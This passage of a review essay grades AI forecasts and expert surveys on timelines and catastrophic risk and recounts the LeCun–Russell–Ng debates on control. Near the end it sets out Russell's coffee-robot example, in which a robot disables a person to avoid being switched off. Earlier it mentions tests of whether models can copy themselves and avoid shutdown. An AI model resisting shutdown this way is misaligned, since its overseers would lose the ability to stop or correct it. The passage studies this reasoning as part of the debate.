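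Brooks marks himself down elsewhere, and he publishes his original wording, so readers can disagree with his grades. Self-grading can be much less accurate than this. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that volunteers judged fewer than half of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 to be correct, whereas Kurzweil had given himself 86 per cent.

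Overall, Brooks has been right about machines that have to move around in the world, and if anything too optimistic about them. He did not predict how much software would learn to do with text. His new predictions, for the ten years to 2036, have the same emphasis. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but this will be hard to grade because he gives no measure of dexterity.

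### What language models would never do

Yann LeCun made a testable prediction without a deadline. In January 2022, he asked Lex Fridman to imagine putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering the question correctly.

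LeCun's claim fails even if later models trained on online discussions of his example, because models also answer versions with a tray and a glass, or a lorry and its load. GPT-4 had trained on some images, but the model behind the first ChatGPT had trained on text alone. LeCun wrongly assumed that text can convey a fact only by stating it. Thousands of sentences about waiters, removal vans and tablecloths make sense only if things move with whatever they rest on, and a model has to learn this regularity to predict such sentences well. The example's failure does not refute his broader view that text is a poor source for learning physical skill, but that view has become harder to test because he has not offered another example that would prove him wrong.

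*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might manage, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning almost any new video game within hours. The two that need an expert are writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four, at the limit of human ability, are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

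Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. Even if it does everything else on the list, it must still produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery with "little or no human involvement". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not count, since Levent Alpöge steered the work. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI could do most office jobs, so a win for Marcus would not show that AGI was far off.

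The odds are ten to one. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage should expect to gain only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or 91 per cent, while Marcus needs a chance of just 9 per cent. As both men warn, the terms are therefore strong evidence of Brundage's confidence but very weak evidence of Marcus's. Both have promised to donate their full sum whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

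The bet is still open, and a panel of judges with wide discretion will decide it. When the bet was new, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That estimate predates every model discussed in the section on tests, including GPT-6 Astra, which has since learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need.

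### Musk's dates

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year. Neither happened. Brooks reports that in October 2025 Musk said Tesla's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year, but by November the target was about 60. Musk also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of December, but it reached none of them. In mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or following in another car.

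These promises also helped sell cars. Buyers paid in advance for software that would supposedly let their Teslas earn money as taxis while they slept. A forecaster who profits from predicting an early date and loses little if he misses it will tend to predict early dates, even if he believes them.

Musk's dates for AI are harder to grade. In May 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered him a bet on it, which he did not accept. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates that forecast mostly false, but notes that models' very uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In November 2026 he declared that superintelligence had arrived, without giving a test for the claim. The 2022 forecast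 was the most cautious of the three and may still prove right.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed forecast from those who expect fast progress and fear the result. It describes month by month how a fictional company might automate its programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. His co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that when they started writing, the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought AGI as likely as not. By publication, 2027 was only their single most likely year, and their medians were later because they gave some chance to much longer delays.

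In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

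Accuracy varied widely between predictions, which the single figure does not show. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. METR's time horizons were 4 per cent ahead of a typical run of the forecasting group's model, but a third behind the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

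The result also depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of the 15 numerical predictions gives 75 per cent. Because seven of them concern computing power, the group averaged within each category first and got the lower figure, which it preferred. That choice is to its credit, because it made the group's own record look worse. The group judged its predictions in words more leniently and found most of them on schedule, though it conceded that one passage had already been true when it was published.

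The forecasts kept changing. In January 2026 the Croatian outlet tportal, following a report in *The Guardian*, reported in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. By spring Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Then, in November, METR published its findings about Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a system in 2027 that would make human AI researchers unnecessary, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

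It is right to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a group that revises several times a year will probably have one version that was accurate, so the April 2025 scenario is the one to grade. The five-month lead also depends on a single company's data and on METR's wide range for the speed-up, and it would probably disappear near the bottom of that range.

### Which way the errors run

Until AGI exists, only predictions that put it too early can be proved wrong. At the end of 2026, the record of past predictions would be the same whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2128. Failures like Simon's are evidence that confident dates deserve little trust, but they cannot show that AGI is still far away.

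Smaller predictions are more informative because they can be either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Nearly all the wrong predictions about cars and robots have been too optimistic. For work done on a screen, the direction of the error depends on the period. Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the actual score was 81. But they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that the forecasters had overshot overall but did not need to change their views much as a result.

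Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the finding supports his earlier view, though he reports that his own forecasts were also too low. Much of the difference from Epoch's result probably comes from including 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of time horizons already seemed clearly too cautious to her by early March.

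Marking predictions simply true or false can also mislead. For 2025, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false. The Brier score, a standard way to score a probability, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. McLau's score is 0.6², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by guessing 50 per cent. But Claude helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and someone who had called the whole idea absurd would have been much further from the truth.

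The end of 2027 is the next important deadline, both for Marcus's wager with Brundage and for the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown, so it could go untested that year if AI companies slow down, as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have asked. The wager has no such exception, so Brundage would owe the $20,000 even if AI fell short only because companies had chosen to slow down.

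## Surveys of researchers, forecasters and executives

A survey such as Donald Michie's can reach researchers who would never have volunteered a forecast, and all of them answer the same question. But readers have often used the answers to support claims that the question did not cover.

### A poll about dates

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the alarm over Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had cited surveys of experts, so Etzioni arranged his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41 per cent) replied. None chose the next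 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

The subtitle of Etzioni's article about the poll said that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. He reached this conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted him as unworried, although he is one of the best-known advocates of work on AI control. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by the same logic, nobody should worry about climate change.

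Dafoe and Russell also thought the poll agreed with Bostrom's data. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a reissue of their paper, reports a median estimate that the chance of machines able to do most human professions would reach 50 per cent between 2040 and 2050. One group was the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that such machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence about danger than Etzioni's poll, because the researchers were asked about danger. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

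Etzioni apologised for quoting an unnamed fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his interpretation. His poll is decent evidence that few senior researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was near. It does not show how far away they thought it was, because the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and 2500. In the latest large survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042. That is 26 years after Etzioni's poll, within the period he considered too distant to worry about.

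### A poll about method

In 2025 AAAI asked its members whether present methods could produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report on the future of the field by a panel of 24 researchers, including Etzioni, Russell and Rodney Brooks. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Among those who answered the question on AGI, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve it. Fortune (2025) wrote that most academics in the field appeared to back Yann LeCun's view of language models.

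The result supports LeCun, though less strongly than the percentage suggests, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered on reasoning and 31 per cent on robots and other AI with a physical body. Only 36 per cent, about 170 people, answered the section on hype, and 79 per cent of those rejected the idea that public perceptions of AI match reality. People annoyed by hype are more likely to fill in a section about it, and *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that Brooks chaired, warns readers about this self-selection.

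The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous, because OpenAI released its first thinking models while the panel was working, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. A respondent who regarded reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a new approach could have expected it to produce AGI and still answered "unlikely". The question also did not ask about dates, so a researcher who thought scaling would fail could still expect someone to invent a better method within five years.

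Many respondents thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, were missing. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is mixed evidence for this claim. A language model did much of the creative work, which counts against it, but symbolic programs did the checking.

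### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the largest series of surveys. Katja Grace, who leads it, argues in the group's *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods. The group published the latest round in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

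AI Impacts asks respondents when they expect machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they expect the same for every *occupation*. The table gives the median dates by which respondents thought each had a 50% chance of having happened. The figures come from Portfolio and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round.

| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
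|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two dates is hard to justify, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task in a solicitor's day better and more cheaply than she can, they can do her job. AI Impacts does not know why the dates differ so much. One possible reason is that the survey asks people to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated before it asks about all occupations. Someone who has just pictured a priest or a prime minister may give a later date than someone thinking about tasks.

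Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance will reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second group's answers imply later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that researchers who are optimistic about their field are over-represented.

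The series is still useful for tracking changes in opinion, because a bias that stays the same from one round to the next cannot explain a change between them. The forecast date for every task barely moved between the 2016 round (2061) and the 2022 round (2059). It then came forward by 12 years in the next round, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also enlarged its pool from two venues to six, which could account for part of that shift. The 2024 round used the same six venues, and the date still came forward by another five years.

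These researchers answered before the release of nearly every model now discussed in this dispute. The survey probably also under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. For both reasons, a survey of the whole field today would likely give a date earlier than 2042, though neither reason indicates how much earlier.

### A later survey with a later date

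The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected such a system in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

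The 2050 date from spring 2026 comes with a condition, so comparing it with the 2042 date from December 2024 does not reliably show whether experts have become more sceptical. The institute asked the panellists when AGI would arrive if most of them came to agree before 2100 that it existed, and the median expert put the chance of that agreement at 80 per cent. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and an even chance only some years later. This calculation is approximate, because medians from two questions need not come from the same people. AI Impacts sets a different condition by telling respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which excludes a world war and perhaps also a long, deliberate slowdown.

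The definitions also differ. The institute's AGI does not have to lay bricks or nurse patients, whereas AI Impacts' machines have to be better than people at everything. The institute's target is easier, yet its panel does not expect it sooner. The wording may be part of the reason, since the institute asks about occupations, and AI Impacts' respondents gave dates for occupations more than half a century later than for tasks. The institute's panel also includes economists, who may expect slower change than computer scientists do.

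When a question has no objective test, forecasters can be asked to predict how a panel will answer it, but the results are easy to misreport. The institute once reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. The figure was actually the average expert's guess at the *share* of panellists who would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the institute corrected its report after criticism. These can be very different. If everyone were certain that 23 per cent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

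The institute has also checked its panel's forecasts against results, and concluded that recent benchmark scores suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at about 30 per cent or less. Claude helped to produce a proof of one of those problems in November 2026.

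This is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but errors in predicting benchmark scores do not show exactly how much earlier. An expert could underestimate every score and still be right about when AI will be able to do accountants' work, because agents do worse on messy work than on tasks that a program can mark. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra came out. Its next estimate of the date will show whether the experts think their errors matter.

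### How likely researchers think disaster is

AI Impacts also asks about the worst outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main version of the question, which asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of future AI advances. In 2023 the median answer from 1,321 people was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. In December 2024 the median was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. These estimates cover more than extinction, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

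The median doubled in about a year, which exaggerates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If a little over one in a hundred had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been lower. The mean rose by only about two points and is probably a fairer measure of the change.

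A minority with very high estimates pulls up the means. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents in the December 2024 survey answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Respondents do disagree about the probability, but even a 1 per cent chance of losing everything would justify a great deal of precaution, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 might support many of the same policies. Few of them could agree with Andrew Ng, whose estimate of one in 10 million is 100,000 times lower than 1 per cent.

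Because the response rate was 10 per cent, the result also depends on who chose to answer. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 34 per cent of all the researchers whom AI Impacts invited, not 51 per cent. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they were busy at AI companies, they would make up 68 per cent. Even the lower figure means that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners. Stronger self-selection can produce much higher estimates. People who came to a public event at Harvard about AI and extinction gave a mean of 50.5 per cent beforehand, about three times the researchers' figure in 2023, though the question was slightly different.

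Survey respondents who are hopeful about advanced AI are often worried about it too. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform people were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more. A news report could accurately describe this group as either optimistic or worried about catastrophe.

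Survey results depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent without more safeguards. They counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Ng could accept that AI might cause a financial loss of that size and still regard extinction as science fiction.

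Researchers' views on what to do also vary with the options they are given. The Decoder reported that in AAAI's 2025 survey, 70 per cent opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it, although 82 per cent wanted AGI from private companies to be under public control. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The events of that autumn may have changed some minds, but the two results are compatible even if they changed none, because "slowing or stopping" includes mild measures that many opponents of a halt could have supported in 2025.

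### What happens when the two sides talk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have not heard each other's arguments, in which case discussion should bring them closer. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some hardly worried at all. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks explaining their reasons to one another and looking for questions that might settle the disagreement.

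By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other, though they largely agreed about the next few years. The sceptics thought that a claim as extreme as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they expected the world to change slowly and institutions to respond. The worried participants thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, so people who expected it to go well had to provide the evidence.

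The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change someone's estimate for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20. A person can accept that a model has a dangerous ability and still expect its developers to contain it.

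The two sides were closer on a much longer timescale. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried participants' was 40 per cent. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted the speed and severity of the harm more than they doubted that AI could cause serious harm at all. The project had only 22 participants, too few to show how common these views are, but it is better evidence than a large poll of why people hold them.

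Severin Field found a similar division among the 111 AI experts he surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One cluster saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's argument that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

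Field suggests that better explanation might therefore change minds. But lack of concern could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The institute's sceptics hardly changed their views after eight weeks of explanation from committed opponents. LeCun, who has argued about these ideas in public for years, is equally unpersuaded. Ignorance probably explains some experts' lack of concern, but not that of the best-known sceptics.

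*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that Field and two colleagues held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that agents would progress from assisting researchers to developing AI by themselves, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. This fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that people with high expectations of the technology are more likely to join those companies, but the difference may also be because company staff see unreleased models that academics do not.

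Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the disagreement is largely not technical. They trace it to assumptions about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. On this view, knowing how to train a neural network gives a person little special authority on AGI. They have a good case on century-long forecasts, but they understate how much of the dispute is about facts. LeCun, for instance, treated whether models can correct their own errors as a question of principle in his lectures, and experiments have since answered part of it.

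### Chief executives and signatories

The opinions of business leaders are weaker evidence than those of technical experts. In June 2023 Yale University polled 119 chief executives at a summit, CNN reported. Eight per cent said that AI could destroy humanity within five years, and 34 per cent said that it could do so within ten. The other 58 per cent said that this could never happen and that they were not worried. On a separate question, 58 per cent said that talk of an AI catastrophe was not overstated. At least 16 per cent must therefore have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that talk of catastrophe was not overstated.

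The executives, who ran companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind for the second question, or may not have thought about it for long. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time. The poll is a useful record of how far the alarm had spread in business by mid-2023, but it provides very little evidence about the danger itself and is too old to show what executives think now.

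Open letters are another common source of claims about what experts believe. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed one in 2026. That is a substantial number of informed people, and signing publicly takes more courage than answering an anonymous survey. But unlike a survey, a letter records only agreement. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' staff signed, or how many others disagreed, agreed but feared for their jobs, or never saw the letter. Because the signatories all endorsed the same text, it also doesn't show whether any one of them thinks the danger is 1 per cent or 50.

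In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including Yoshua Bengio, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited the scientists and experts who had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented the statement as the uniform judgement of a deeply divided field. In AI Impacts' survey that October, half of the researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or less. Many of them could still have signed the statement, since a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to make preventing it a global priority.

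## Whether doubt about general AI removes the danger

Some technology leaders who doubt that AGI is near also conclude that nobody needs to prepare for losing control of it. Andrew Ng has said that the danger is too distant to work on. Yann LeCun has said that people will control the machines they design, and that machines have no instinct to survive or dominate. Each of these premises could be true without the danger going away.

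### Overpopulation on Mars

In a 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI "from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem there in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, Ng wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He also inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had by then been trained on more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

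In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that the right time to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also objected that nobody was trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

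The asteroid comparison shows that a distant danger can still need attention now. But the danger in that comparison is already established, because astronomers have calculated the asteroid's orbit and know it is coming. A sceptic can reply that nobody has made a similar calculation for superintelligence.

A sceptic might instead think early AGI unlikely but not impossible. For example, she might give it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years. If learning to control AGI would take 15 years of research, then even if the research starts today, she accepts a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive first. The table shows how that chance grows if the research starts later, for her and for two other people, assuming that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year.

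| Research starts | 2% chance of AGI within 15 years | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| In 5 years | 2.7% | 13% | 60% |
| In 10 years | 3.3% | 16% | 69% |
| In 15 years | 4% | 19% | 75% |

AGI that arrived before adequate safeguards would not necessarily cause extinction. If it did so one time in 20, the sceptic who starts work on safeguards now would face a risk of one in 200. Ng's estimate for a century is one in 10 million, and his doubts about timing explain very little of the difference. Even if he gave AGI only a 1 per cent chance of arriving this century, he would have to think it would cause extinction just once in 100,000 times. His estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a belief that AGI would be safe, and the Mars comparison gives no reason to believe that.

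LeCun offered a better argument for waiting. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from 2023, he asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist, or safe jet engines before aeroplanes existed. Early safety researchers can easily study the wrong kind of machine. A year of safety research in 2015 was probably worth less than a year in 2026, when researchers could study working agents.

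This argument is a reason to do most of the safety work later, but some questions, such as how to tell a machine what people want, arise for almost any design. The argument also weakens as the technology takes shape. Working agents now exist, and LeCun's blueprint for a different kind of system already includes safety rules, so by his own standard engineers now have something concrete to make safe.

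### What aviation could learn from

LeCun told Ng in the same conversation that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would very probably be clever enough to give it good objectives. He expected some early mistakes. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and there were no traffic signals, but people fixed these problems over time. Regulators eventually made sure cars and aircraft were safe, and he saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies. Ng said much the same in October 2026. NDTV Profit quotes him saying that people cannot control aeroplanes perfectly but, after repeatedly finding and fixing problems, "can now control airplanes pretty well".

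The history of the first jet airliner supports them. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people, and the authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The test showed that the pressure changes of repeated flights weakened the metal. Manufacturers everywhere could then build safer aircraft.

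That success depended on conditions that might not hold for a very capable AI. The crashes were terrible but did not threaten humanity as a whole, so people could investigate them, and the authorities could ground every other Comet. Engineers could also rely on tank tests because the metal cracked as it would in flight, but an AI model might behave well in tests and differently in use.

In a 2019 Facebook exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yoshua Bengio wrote that the mistakes of weak agents had always been limited and local. As agents become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. If a mistake could permanently end human control, people would have to prevent it from happening even once, because they could not learn from it afterward and try again.

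Even an accident that humanity survives can stop an industry from improving. Russell notes that the world added net nuclear capacity about a tenth as fast from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Cost and competition from other fuels also contributed to the slowdown. But anyone who wants the benefits of AI has a reason to prevent a similar disaster, whether or not they expect AGI.

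In the 2019 exchange, LeCun compared fears of badly chosen objectives to fears of cars without brakes. Such cars would kill people, but he asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build them. Russell replied that clever people set bad objectives all the time, and LeCun had himself given an example when he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. Facebook had given a system that reached billions of people an objective the company later regretted. LeCun considered this unremarkable because Facebook had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

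The example supports both men, because clever engineers did choose the wrong objective and they were able to change it. LeCun suggested that he and Russell could agree that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence and had a bad objective nobody could change.

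LeCun was less convincing when he wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which many people regard as at least close to an existential threat. Fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, and people were slow to correct the result even though the companies operated under human laws. LeCun himself had said that failing to keep corporations and governments in line was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

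Ng also argued that people can switch AI off. In 2023 he contrasted AI with an engineered germ. Even the most powerful governments cannot recall a germ once it escapes, but they can make companies shut down their servers. The argument is strong for today's systems, provided somebody notices the problem in time and is willing to accept the losses a shutdown would cause. Russell thinks it fails for a superintelligence, which would have foreseen the attempt and prevented it. He compares switching off such a machine to beating the Go program AlphaGo by simply putting stones on the right squares. His reply assumes that the machine is far better than people at practical strategy, which a machine that excels at mathematics might not be.

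Bengio suspected that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. If failure killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the remaining 0.1 per cent chance would amount to eight million expected deaths. So two people who agree on the probability could still disagree about whether to build the machine.

### Why a coffee robot might resist shutdown

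The exchange began in 2019 with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two were connected in primate evolution. The two do not always go together, since orangutans are intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals instincts that helped them survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve, so they have no such instincts, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Zador and LeCun were more worried about weapons, lost jobs and unforeseen side effects.

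Russell accepted that nobody would build in a survival instinct. He argued that a machine could resist shutdown without one, and gave an example in the form of a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which actions have known chances of leading to various results and rewards. With a few symbols added, it runs as follows:

1. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee and nothing for anything else.
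2. There is some probability *p*, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way. If it ignores this, its average reward is 1 − *p*.
3. The robot also has a button that disables the person. If it presses the button, nobody can stop it, and its average reward is 1.
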